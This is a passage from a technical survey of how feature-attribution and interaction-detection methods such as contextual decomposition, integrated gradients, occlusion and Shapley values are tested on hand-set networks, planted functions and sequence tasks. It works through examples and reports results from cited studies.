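A method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. CD does not have this property, but build-up, occlusion and IG do. Build-up and occlusion have it because they use only the network's outputs, and IG has it because a function's slopes don't depend on how a network computes the function.

The AND neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), shows this. We can add a linear layer with no activation function in front of it. The new layer computes a − 1 and passes b on unchanged, and the neuron adds the two values and applies the ReLU. The output stays the same for every input. When both inputs are 1, CD gives each feature 0.5 in the original network because it splits the bias evenly. In the new network, only a feeds the unit with the bias, so CD assigns the whole bias to a. Feature a then gets 1 − 1 = 0,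 and b gets 1.

The scores can get stranger if the first layer computes a − 3 and the neuron adds 2 to compensate. The neuron then receives −2 from a's side and 1 from b's side, and CD splits the bias of 2 in the same 2:1 proportion. Feature a gets −2 + 1.33 = −0.67, which the ReLU turns into 0, and b gets 1.67.

| Wiring of the AND neuron | a | b | a and b | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
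| CD on ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| CD on ReLU((a − 1) + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CD on ReLU((a − 3) + b + 2) | 0 | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 |

Rewiring of this kind can't help CD detect the interaction. However the tester spreads the constant over linear layers, CD's parts for a and b add up to 1 before the ReLU. The ReLU can only raise a negative part to 0, so the parts add up to at least 1 afterwards. The pair's score is exactly 1, so the surplus is never positive.

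A defender of CD could reply that this sensitivity is intended, because CD describes the computation as well as the function, and two networks that reach the same output by different steps should get different explanations. If so, CD's scores should correspond to some effect of intervening on those steps.

In the network with a − 1, the neuron receives 0 from a's side and 1 from b's side. Setting a's internal value to 0 leaves the output at 1, and setting b's to 0 lowers it to 0. These losses match CD's scores, so the defence works here. But the score of 0 still misdescribes a. Without a, a's internal value is −1 and the output is 0, so the output depends on a just as much as on b.

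The defence fails in the network with a − 3. Setting a's internal value from −2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, and setting b's value to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0. The losses are therefore −2 and 1, while CD's scores are 0 and 1.67. Keeping one value and deleting the other also gives changes of −2 and 1. The 1.67 comes from CD's rule for sharing the bias. Deleting b's share of the bias along with b's value would make that rule part of the ground truth CD is tested against.

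The reply is more convincing when two networks really do work differently. Exclusive-or can also take the form

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a),

where each neuron detects one feature without the other. This network agrees with the earlier one on all four on-off inputs, though not in between: at a = b = 0.5 the outputs are 0 and 1. CD gives 1 to a, 1 to b and 0 to the pair, so everything is correct, including the surplus of −2. With no biases to share, CD is the same as build-up. One tester could therefore report that CD misses exclusive-or completely, and another that it explains exclusive-or perfectly, depending on which network each of them happened to write.

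Hao compared two LSTMs that decide whether a string of letters contains a followed by b, b by c, c by d, or d by c, with any letters in between. One LSTM keeps counters, and the other steps through the states of a simple automaton. They classify every string identically, but each method gave very different scores for the two.

To measure this, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no such pair was left, and recorded the percentage of the string deleted. The best possible average was 42.7%, and random deletion averaged 96.1%. IG came close to the best on the counting network, at 47.5%, but was barely better than random deletion on the automaton, at 94.9%. Occlusion was more consistent, at 61.8% on the counting network and 52.6% on the automaton.

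This is consistent with IG's implementation invariance. The two LSTMs agree on whole letters, but IG's path also passes through fractions of letters, which never occur as real inputs and on which the two can differ. Hao found the same effect within the counting design, where three versions whose counter steps differed by less than 0.001 produced visibly different IG scores. A setting called u controls how sharply the step responds to a letter. In a counter that moves by tanh(u · x), a letter at a tenth of its full value moves the counter by 0.66 when u is 8 and by almost exactly 1 when u is 64.

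### Baselines in larger networks

Designing the data without also setting the weights may not be enough to establish which features a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. It classified both images correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it was still right every time on the edge objects but only half the time on the central ones. A ground truth that listed both objects as used would therefore have been wrong for this network.

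Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network finds the most common foreground colour in an image. A colour detector checks the red, green and blue values of each pixel and computes

ReLU(red matches + green matches + blue matches − 2),

which is 1 only if all three match. This is a three-way version of the AND neuron. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour. The answer key gives +1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other foreground colours and 0 to the background.

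The designers also built in a flaw that trained networks often have. If a pixel's colour is neither a target nor the background, extra channels switch on and disturb the count. The background is a very dark grey, with the value 20 in each colour channel. Black looks almost the same, but it switches on the extra channels.

A method passed the test if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.5. Precision here is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the share of the relevant pixels that the attribution covers. IG and occlusion passed with the dark grey background as the baseline and failed with black. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both methods need the correct baseline, which is sound practical advice because black is a common default. But occlusion with a black baseline correctly measures how this network responds to black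 patches, and it fails the test because the answer key is based on a different baseline.

Hao's automaton network has a similar problem. Occlusion replaces a letter with zeros, which reset this network to its starting state. The letter's score then depends on whether the network would classify the letters after it, on their own, differently from the whole string. The scores looked erratic until Hao traced them to this reset, and a tester can only trace them this way by knowing every weight.

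Zhang and colleagues also used their answer key to check three tests that evaluate attribution methods by changing pixels and observing the output. They ranked eight methods with each test and compared the rankings with the one from the answer key. The rank correlations were 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 in the network with the flaw, and 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 in a version without it. Eight methods are too few for precise correlations, but all three tests agreed less with the answer key in the network with the flaw, where the altered pixels disturbed the count.

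### Where the answer key puts an interaction

A method that scores features one at a time has to assign the effect of an interaction to individual features, and so do the ground-truth scores it is tested against. Lee and colleagues do this in three different ways. In their cancellation network, they credit the continuous feature with its separate effect and the cancelling feature with the change in output when it is added. On ReLU(a − b), this would give 1 to a and −1 to b, so the whole interaction is assigned to b.

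In another of their networks, a feature c that is 0 or 1 selects the weight of a continuous feature x. Suppose the weight is 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1, and the input is x = 1, c = 1. The output is 1 with only x, 0 with only c, and 3 with both, so the interaction effect is 2. The key assigns 3 to x and 0 to c, so this time the continuous feature gets the whole interaction. When all the inputs to a logical AND are true, the key divides the change in output equally among them.

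IG matched the key for the weight-selecting network exactly, while the sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073. But the Shapley value splits a pair's interaction equally, which gives 2 to x and 1 to c in the example. These values and the key's 3 and 0 follow from the same four outputs, so at least part of the reported error comes from using a different convention to divide credit. Scoring against the cancellation key would likewise penalize a method that correctly reported the separate effects of a and b as 1 and 0.

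Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, avoid this choice by comparing sums. They write a model as a sum of terms and treat the value of each term as its true contribution. They then link every term to every score that shares a feature with it, and within each linked set compare only the total of the terms with the total of the scores. For 3ab + 5c with all features at 1, c must get 5, and the scores of a and b must add up to 3, however the method divides it between them.

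However, some wrong answers pass the test. In 2a + b + 3ab, every term is linked to every other, so the test checks only the total. The way a formula is written can also be misleading. One of their example formulas contains log(x₁x₄) as a single term, but for positive values this equals log x₁ + log x₄, so the two features do not interact. Counting such a term as an interaction links features that could have been checked separately, which makes the test more lenient.

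Carmichael and Scheirer tested five methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. The errors of all five grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. They also tested models fitted to real data, measuring error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the scores are proportional to the truth. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had average errors between 0.000 and 0.049. LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, had errors between 0.062 and 0.949. The five methods did not include IG, occlusion or CD.

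Keys for single features also leave group scores untested. Another network by Zhang and colleagues counts the white pixels in an image and returns the remainder after division by 30. The key gives 1 to each white pixel and 0 to each black one, and IG achieved the best possible precision and recall on nearly every image. If an image has 100 white pixels, the output is 10. Removing any one of them lowers the output to 9, but removing eleven raises it to 29. The occlusion score is therefore 1 for each white pixel and −19 for the group of eleven, so a method could get a perfect score on this test and still be badly wrong about the group.

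Hao's letter task has the same gap. In the string "aacb", occlusion gives both a's a score of 0 on the counting network because either one is enough to form a pair with b, but removing both changes the answer. Occluding the two a's as a group would have shown this, but Hao scored letters only one at a time.

### What the impossibility theorems prove about IG

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that IG scores cannot reliably answer such questions without further assumptions about the network.

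Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorems also require a baseline that extends outside the small range of changes in question, and a class of models rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

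Under these conditions, choose any behaviour near the input and any number. Some model in the class has that behaviour and also gives the feature that number as its score. Three functions of one feature illustrate this, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0:

- −2x + 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)
- 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)
- 0

All three output 0 at both the input and the baseline, so IG gives x a score of 0 each time. If x rises to 1.1, the outputs become 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and we can't tell from the score which of these will happen. In the hand-set exclusive-or, IG also scores a as 0, yet raising a from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output by 0.1.

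Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on hypothesis tests. A test here is any rule that turns a score into a prediction, such as "the output will rise" or "the output will fall". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it predicts a rise across all models where the output rises, and its specificity is the lowest probability that it doesn't predict a rise across all models where the output falls. For complete and linear methods, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

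This is a worst-case result over a class of models. It doesn't prove that IG fails on every network, or that IG miscalculates the quantity it defines. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, but it doesn't cover interaction effects measured from a baseline. They also prove an average-case result for the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the input is 1. If the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1, a complete and linear score and the slope have different signs between a quarter and half of the time. In their experiments with trained networks, IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing on questions of this kind.

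The theorems don't cover occlusion, build-up or CD, because these methods aren't complete. On the AND neuron, the occlusion scores of a and b add up to 2, although the output changes by 1. On ReLU(a − b), the CD scores add up to 1, although the output doesn't change. A method that the theorems don't cover can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is also how a tester finds the true effects in a hand-set network.

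### Hand-set and trained weights

A method that fails on a single hand-set network is not faithful in general, but the failure may rarely matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and Lee and colleagues warn that results on hand-set networks may not hold for real ones.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the data for each test. On the cancellation task, IG's error fell from 0.175 on the hand-set network to 0.060 on the trained ones, while that of the sampled Shapley values rose slightly, from 0.055 to 0.068. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so the slopes are rarely all zero at once. If so, the hand-set network exaggerates a real weakness of IG. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the trained networks made errors on this task and the answer key may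 not describe them exactly.

The uncertainty is greater for CD. Hao proposed it as a candidate for this kind of test, but neither Hao, Zhang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues ran it. In the small examples, CD is right or wrong about the same on-off function depending on the wiring, which the tester chooses when setting the weights. A network trained on exclusive-or might learn either of the two designs above, a mixture of them, or something else.

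## Testing on networks trained on functions with planted interactions

A tester who sets a network's weights also chooses its wiring, and CD's scores depend on the wiring. To test a method on wiring that comes from training, the tester can plant the interactions in a function and train a model on data from it:

1. Choose a function and list the groups of features that interact in it.
2. Draw random inputs and compute the outputs, with or without added noise.
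3. Train a model on part of the data.
4. Confirm on held-out data that the model fits.
5. Run the method on the model and score every candidate pair or group.
6. Compare the scores with the list.

The list describes the function, while the method explains the model. Step 4 is all that connects the two.

### The functions and the answer key

*Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) used four simple functions to test Mahé, the method for explaining interactions introduced there. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a harder suite of ten functions taken from earlier work. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) used a single function with eight features. The table shows one function from each paper, with the features numbered from 1.

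| Used by | Function | Groups that interact | Features that only act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsang and colleagues | x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + … + x₁₀ | {1, 2} | 3 to 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | x₁x₂ + 2^(x₃+x₅+x₆) + 2^(x₃+x₄+x₅+x₇) + sin(x₇ · sin(x₈+x₉)) + arccos(0.9x₁₀) | {1, 2}, {3, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 5, 7}, {7, 8, 9} | 10 |
| Butler and colleagues | 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈ | {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6}, {6, 7, 8} | 4 |

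The exponents in the second function contain only sums, but 2^(x₃+x₅+x₆) is the product of 2^x₃, 2^x₅ and 2^x₆, so the three features interact. Testers who score only pairs usually count every pair inside a larger interacting group as true, which gives 12 true pairs out of 45 in the second function.

A list like this describes the whole function, but a correct method can still give a planted pair a score of zero at a particular input. The earlier formula for the interaction effect of a product still applies when the baseline is random rows of independent data, but Oh notes that the features' averages replace the baseline values. For 5x₃x₄ with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected effect is 0.45 at (0.8, 0.8), −0.45 at (0.8, 0.2), and 0 whenever either feature is 0.5.

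A network can pass the fit check in step 4 without having learned a small planted interaction. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 points per function and report mean squared errors below 0.003 on test data. If x and y are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the product c·xy has a variance of c²/9. Ignoring this term would add c²/9 to a network's mean squared error, an amount below 0.003 for any c up to about 0.16.

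The share of variance that a model explains can also be misleading. In the first function in the table, the product x₁x₂ contributes 1/25 of the output's variance, so an additive model would explain 96% of it. If the term were 10x₁x₂, which Tsang and colleagues also tested, an additive model would explain 19%. A more direct check is to run the trained model on the four combinations of values for a planted pair, at many inputs, and compare its interaction effects with those of the function.

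### Measuring detection, size and sign

Suppose the function is 5x₁x₂ − 2x₃x₄, all features equal 1, and the baseline is zero. A method returns these scores:

| Pair | True interaction effect | Method's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3, 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |

R-precision is the share of true pairs among the R highest-ranked pairs, where R is the number of true pairs, here 2. The two pairs with the highest absolute scores are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Only one of them is a true pair, so R-precision is 0.5.

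The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair outranks a randomly chosen false one. Pair {1, 2} outranks all four false pairs and {3, 4} outranks three of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

The mean squared error, which accounts for the size of the effects, is (1² + 3² + 1.5² + 0.5²)/6 = 2.08. The sign is right for one of the two true pairs.

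R-precision and AUC depend only on the ranking, so doubling every score or reversing every sign changes neither measure. Occlusion's surplus, which reverses the sign of the interaction effect, could therefore get a perfect AUC here. If CD's surplus is 0 for every pair, all pairs tie and the AUC is 0.5.

AUC can also be high when a method fails at the task. Eight features form 28 pairs. If only one pair interacts and the method ranks it second, the AUC is 26/27, or 0.96, but the R-precision is 0.

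When the tester plants no interactions, there are no true pairs, so neither measure is defined. The tester can instead count the pairs whose scores exceed a threshold, or report the largest score relative to the standard deviation of the output.

### ACD in the Mahé experiment

Three of the four functions in the Mahé experiment contain a single product (x₁x₂, 10x₁x₂ or 10x₁x₂x₃), and the fourth contains exp(|x₁ + x₂|). The remaining features simply add to the output. Tsang and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network of fully connected layers), an LSTM, and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) on each function. They used ACD to explain the MLP and the LSTM, a Shapley-based method to explain XGBoost, and Mahé to explain all three.

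Mahé draws inputs near the one it explains and trains a small network to predict the model's outputs on them. It then looks for features with strong connections to the same hidden unit and fits a separate small network to each interaction it finds.

Tsang and colleagues measured detection by R-precision, with R equal to 1 because each function has one planted interaction. To test estimates of interaction size, they gave each method the interacting features and computed the mean squared error of its interaction scores at 1,000 points near each input. They ran ten trials with 20 inputs each and retrained the models from new random starting weights between trials.

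They concluded that only Mahé could both detect the interactions and fit their size. They also noted that ACD would have to search every possible group when the number of interacting features is unknown. Ten features, for example, form 1,013 groups of two or more.

This is weak evidence against CD's group scores, because the search is part of how ACD finds groups, not how CD scores them. The comparison of sizes also favoured Mahé, which fits its networks directly to the model's outputs near the input.

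The choice of ground truth matters for the fourth function. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the term exp(|x₁ + x₂|) is 2.72, the group score from a baseline of zero is 1.72, and the interaction effect is 0.42. A method could match any one of these numbers and miss the other two. The three quantities are equal for the three products.

In the later Archipelago study, Tsang and colleagues criticised Mahé's scores because the scores aren't uniquely determined when interactions share features. Tests on the four functions couldn't reveal this problem, since each function has only one interaction.

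The other experiments in this section did not include CD or ACD on planted functions, so they do not show whether a network trained on exclusive-or learns weights for which CD's surplus is correct. A tester could find out by training several networks from different starting weights, computing CD's surplus for every pair of inputs, and comparing it with the interaction effect from four runs of the same network.

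### Detection tests

Liu and colleagues used the ten-function suite to compare six interaction detectors. Two of them detect interactions from a trained network's weights. Neural interaction detection (NID) looks for features with strong connections to the same first-layer unit. Liu and colleagues' own method, persistence interaction detection (PID), adds the network's connections one at a time, strongest first. It scores a group of features by how far the connection strength falls between when the group first connects to the output and when another feature joins the group.

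PID had an average AUC of 0.957 and NID had 0.951, a difference much smaller than the reported spread of more than 0.06 for each. Additive Groves, which is based on decision trees, averaged 0.87, and three older statistical methods averaged between 0.70 and 0.76.

PID's lowest AUC on any function was 0.80, even though the networks fitted the data well. The AUC doesn't distinguish interactions that PID missed from interactions that the networks hadn't learned. Liu and colleagues also found that both weight-based detectors were sensitive to how strongly training penalised large weights.

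NID and PID, as used here, give one score per group for the whole network, so the results do not show whether a group score is right for a particular input.

Tsang and colleagues tested scores for a particular input by running ArchDetect, Archipelago's detector, on four formulas with 40 features. All features were 1 at the input and −1 at the baseline. They used the formulas themselves as the models, so poor fit could not explain an error.

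All six detectors had an AUC of at least 0.94 on the first formula, which contains products of pairs. The second formula contains two ANDs of 20 features each. Each AND returns 1 if all its features have their real values and −1 otherwise. ArchDetect still had an AUC of 1 on this formula, but the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index both fell to 0.50, and NID fell to 0.52.

Tsang and colleagues say that the other methods were not designed to detect such interactions, but this is doubtful for the Shapley interaction index. The exact index gives a score of 2/19, or about 0.11, to a pair that shares one AND, twice that to a pair that shares both, and 0 to every other pair, which would rank the pairs perfectly. The AUC of 0.50 therefore probably comes from estimating the index by sampling. The two features in a pair interact only when the other 18 features of their AND are present.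 If each feature is present half the time, this happens in about one of every 262,000 random draws.

The formulas also suit ArchDetect, because Tsang and colleagues chose interactions that at least one of ArchDetect's two contexts would reveal. ArchDetect can detect the interaction in the fourth formula that requires two real values and one baseline value. None of the formulas has a four-way mixture like the earlier abc(1 − d), which ArchDetect can miss.

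### Applying integrated gradients two and three times

Applying IG twice gives second-order scores, which equal Integrated Hessians for two different features. Butler and colleagues also applied IG a third time to score triples. They drew 500 inputs, computed the third function in the first table for each, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fitted a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process interpolates smoothly between training points, so it has none of the kinks that make second derivatives a problem in ReLU networks.

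They plotted the scores for the fitted model next to those for the exact function, which helps separate the model's errors from the method's. They report that the second-order scores agreed with the planted interactions and that the third-order scores recovered the expected structure. This evidence is limited to a visual comparison on one synthetic function, without an error measure.

Even with a perfect fit, second-order scores can't always identify a three-way interaction. Take the term 3x₁x₂x₃ with all features at 1 and a baseline of zero. IG splits a product equally among its features, so applying it twice gives 1/3 to each of the nine ordered combinations of two features, including a feature with itself. The function

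(4/3)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3

has exactly the same nine scores, although it contains only pairwise interactions.

Third-order scores differ between the two functions. For the product, the score for features 1, 2 and 3 is 1/9 in each of the six orders, and for the pairwise function it is 0. But the product's six scores add up to only 0.67, while the true three-way interaction effect is 3. The rest goes to combinations that repeat a feature. The method would therefore pass a test that checked only whether the triple had a nonzero score, but fail one that compared sizes.

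### Comparing the true function with fitted models

Oh designed a benchmark that runs the same methods on the true function and on models fitted to its data. It has eight features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and eight scenarios:

| Scenario | Function |
|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ |
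| Exclusive-or | exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, plus 0.5x₃ |
| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ |
| Correlated | as in "Pair", with a correlation of about 0.8 between x₁ and x₃ |

For each scenario, Oh trained a random forest (which averages many decision trees), an XGBoost model and an MLP on 3,000 rows with a little noise. Each method then scored all 28 pairs at 20 inputs, and Oh repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

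Oh's method, localized case-based feature importance (CBFI), measures a pair's interaction effect with all other features at their real values and averages it over 200 baseline rows from the data. Oh compared it mainly with k-SII, a version of the Shapley interaction index whose scores add up to the prediction. For the tree models, Oh also computed exact Shapley interaction values with TreeSHAP.

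The table shows the average R-precision in the seven scenarios with planted interactions. The last two columns show the largest score for any pair in the additive scenario, in standard deviations of the output.

| Explained model | CBFI | k-SII | TreeSHAP | False score, CBFI | False score, k-SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.069 | 0.042 |
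| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.912 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| MLP | 0.856 | 0.948 | – | 0.023 | 0.012 |

Both methods are almost perfect on the true function, so the errors appear only with fitted models. Some of these may not be the methods' errors, because the random forests learned small interactions from additive data, and a faithful method should report them.

Other errors do come from the method. CBFI was less precise than k-SII mainly when several interactions were present, and Oh attributes this to sampling noise that competed with weak effects.

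Averaging over inputs hides most of these mistakes. When Oh averaged each pair's scores, all three methods ranked the true pairs first for every scenario and model. A tester who reported only the averages would overstate how reliable the methods are for a single prediction.

Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure that gives each pair one score for the whole model, did worse. Its R-precision was 1 on the true functions and the random forests, but 0.54 on XGBoost and 0.15 on the MLPs.

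The methods nearly always got the sign right on fitted models. CBFI agreed with the sign from Oh's formula at least 99% of the time, and k-SII about 97% of the time. The sizes were also close, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99 for all methods. These figures cover only scenarios in which the formula gives the expected effect.

In a separate test, Oh used k-SII scores to classify how a feature acts. The scores alone identified amplified, reversed and independent effects at least 99% of the time, but never distinguished a redundant feature from one that another feature had switched off. These two cases had equal interaction effects in Oh's earlier example. Adding the combined effect of all other features raised accuracy to 70–89% for redundant features and 73–76% for switched-off ones.

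The task also gets harder with more features. Oh planted five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features in tree models. TreeSHAP found 80% of the pairs with 10 features and 74% with 200.

### Correlated features

Features don't have to move together perfectly, as a and b did in the earlier example, for their interaction to be difficult to learn. Suppose x and y follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The best additive function for approximating the product xy is a constant plus a multiple of x² + y², and it explains

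4ρ² / (1 + ρ²)²

of the product's variance. This share is 0 when the features are independent, 64% when ρ is 0.5 and 95% when ρ is 0.8. A model can therefore replace most of the planted interaction with two curved separate effects and still fit well. More data would expose the difference, but a model trained on a small or noisy sample may never learn the interaction.

A correlated feature can also replace another one inside an interaction. In Oh's correlated scenario, x₃ interacts with x₄, and x₁ is correlated with x₃, so a model could use x₁x₄ in place of some of x₃x₄. A method that faithfully reported this would lose points because {1, 4} isn't on the list of planted interactions.

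When two features are nearly identical, a model may ignore one of them almost completely. When Oh made x₂ a near-copy of x₁, XGBoost relied mainly on one of them, and CBFI labelled x₂ as inactive at 72% of the inputs. Ground truth that lists x₂ as active describes the data but not this model.

More realistic replacement values don't necessarily help. Oh repeated the correlated scenario, taking baseline values from similar rather than random rows of the training data. CBFI's R-precision stayed at 1 on the true function, but was only 0.79 on the random forest and 0.84 on XGBoost and the MLP. CBFI recovered the planted pair more accurately with random rows, although these can create combinations of values that never occur in the data, where a fitted model has to extrapolate.

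In Mahé, Tsang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by changing the features around the input independently of one another. They point out that interaction signals otherwise spread and weaken among correlated features. But this removes correlations only from the data that Mahé generates for its own small network. If correlations in the original training data led the model being explained to learn the wrong interaction, Mahé can at best report that interaction.

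### Planting effects in real data

Most synthetic suites use independent features and short formulas, so they may underestimate false alarms on real data. Statisticians sometimes use plasmode data instead, which keep the structure of a real dataset but include effects of known size.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to audits of language models. Models answered 82 questionnaire items about each of 10,000 invented people, who differed in six attributes such as age, religion and gender. The audit looks for pairs of attributes whose joint effect on the answers differs from the sum of their separate effects.

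They then built 150 datasets from the same people and the models' own answers. These datasets kept each attribute's separate effect but removed every interaction, so any pair that an audit flagged was a false alarm.

Many existing audits flag a pair of attributes as interacting when the answers for the pair lie further from a reference than the answers for either attribute alone. Rahul and colleagues show that this rule also flags pairs whose effects only add. Suppose one attribute raises the anxiety score by 3 and another raises the depression score by 4. If the effects add, someone with both attributes is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, so the rule flags the pair even though the attributes don't interact.

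With the usual significance test, this older rule flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs in each dataset. A method that compares each pair with an additive prediction flagged an average of 0.09 pairs. Rahul and colleagues also planted interactions of known size. The additive method found 84% of them, while the older rule found 32%, even with a better significance test. It is important to report both false alarms and the share of planted interactions found, because a method that never flagged anything would have no false alarms but would also miss every interaction.

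A tester could adapt this approach to attribution methods as follows:

1. Keep the real inputs, including their correlations.
2. Fit an additive model to the real outputs, shuffle its errors among the rows, and add them back to its predictions.
3. Train a network on these new outputs and run the attribution method on it.
4. For every pair with a large score, run the network on the four combinations of real and baseline values. If the interaction effect is near zero, the score is a false alarm. Otherwise, the network has learned an interaction that the data do not contain.
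5. Plant interactions of known size and repeat the test to see how many the method finds.

Some interactions come from the scale of the output. Rahul and colleagues found that rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale created interactions and raised every method's error rate. With rounding, their additive method gave at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, although its target was 5%. Suppose the unrounded answer is 1 with neither of two attributes, and each attribute adds 0.3. After rounding, the answer is 1 with neither attribute or only one, but 2 with both. The interaction effect is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, although it was 0 before rounding.

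The same thing happens in a classifier that turns its internal score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two features each add 2 to a score of 0, the probability is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with only one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction effect on the probability is −0.28. A tester who plants purely additive effects in the score should therefore apply the attribution method to the score, because a method applied to the probability would correctly report an interaction.

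## Testing on sequence tasks with known rules

The planted functions in the previous tests treated their features as unordered, but text has an order. CD's original rules are for LSTMs, which use gates to control what they keep in memory. A sequence task with a known rule can show whether a method handles these gates correctly, because the tester knows which positions should affect the output and how.

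### Adding and subtracting two numbers

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses two simple arithmetic tasks. Each step of a sequence holds two values. At most steps, the first value is 0 and the second is a random number that the network should ignore. At two steps, a and b, the first value is the number and the second is 0. The network has to add the numbers at a and b in one task, and subtract the number at b from the number at a in the other. For the sequence (0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0), the answer to the subtraction task is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

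An LSTM with a single hidden unit can learn either task. Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks on each, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001, and computed a score for every step. If a method is right, its score for step a should have a correlation of 100% with the number at that step. Its score for step b should have a correlation with that step's number of 100% in addition and −100% in subtraction. All other steps should score zero.

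On addition, CD, occlusion and two other methods had correlations above 99.9%. Gradient × input multiplies each value by the slope of the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network in shares, and the version shown here gives the gates no share. The results on subtraction were very different:

| Method | Correlation at a | Correlation at b | Share of the scores on a and b |
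|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | −100% | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| LRP | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| CD | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |

To subtract the numbers, a network has to use its gates to track which came first, which it doesn't need to do to add them. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates were on the flat parts of their activation functions, where CD's way of splitting an activation is inaccurate. CD's correlations also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 percentage points. These results are direct evidence against CD's scores for single features on trained LSTMs, but not against its group scores, which Arras and colleagues did not test. They also left out IG, citing earlier comparisons in which it did worse than CD and LRP.

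The case against occlusion is weaker. Arras and colleagues point out that the networks were trained only on inputs with two numbers, so an input with one missing was unfamiliar. If a network returns a fixed value whenever the second number is missing, the occlusion score of step b is the first number minus the second, minus a constant. The correlation of that score with the second number would be −71%, close to the measured average of −69%. If this is what happened, occlusion correctly described how the networks respond to a missing number, and it scored poorly because the expected scores came from the subtraction formula.

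### A grammar as the answer key

Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction scores with formal grammars, which are exact rules for generating strings of symbols. They trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from minimally corrupted copies, and kept only the tasks on which the networks classified every training and test string correctly. They argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by learning the rule, and so must link the same positions as the grammar.

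In the simplest of their languages, which uses the identity rule, the first two of up to 20 symbols are the same and the rest are random. Changing one of the first two symbols corrupts the string, so "aabcb" might become "cabcb". Neither symbol alone distinguishes valid strings from corrupted ones. With three possible symbols, there are only nine combinations for the first two positions, and a network that classifies all nine correctly must be comparing those positions.

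Their second language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". Jumelet and Zuidema corrupt a string by changing one bracket into any other. Perfect accuracy on this task is not enough to support their argument, because a network could classify every string correctly by counting, without learning which brackets belong together. A well-formed string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]", and changing one bracket always makes at least one of these pairs unequal. A network that only counts would also accept "([)]", which has the right counts but the wrong nesting, but the corrupted strings never include such a case.

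The networks in the study were LSTMs with 20 hidden units. Jumelet and Zuidema report similar results for transformers, the architecture of most current language models, in which each position can draw directly on the others through attention.

### Ranking each symbol's partners

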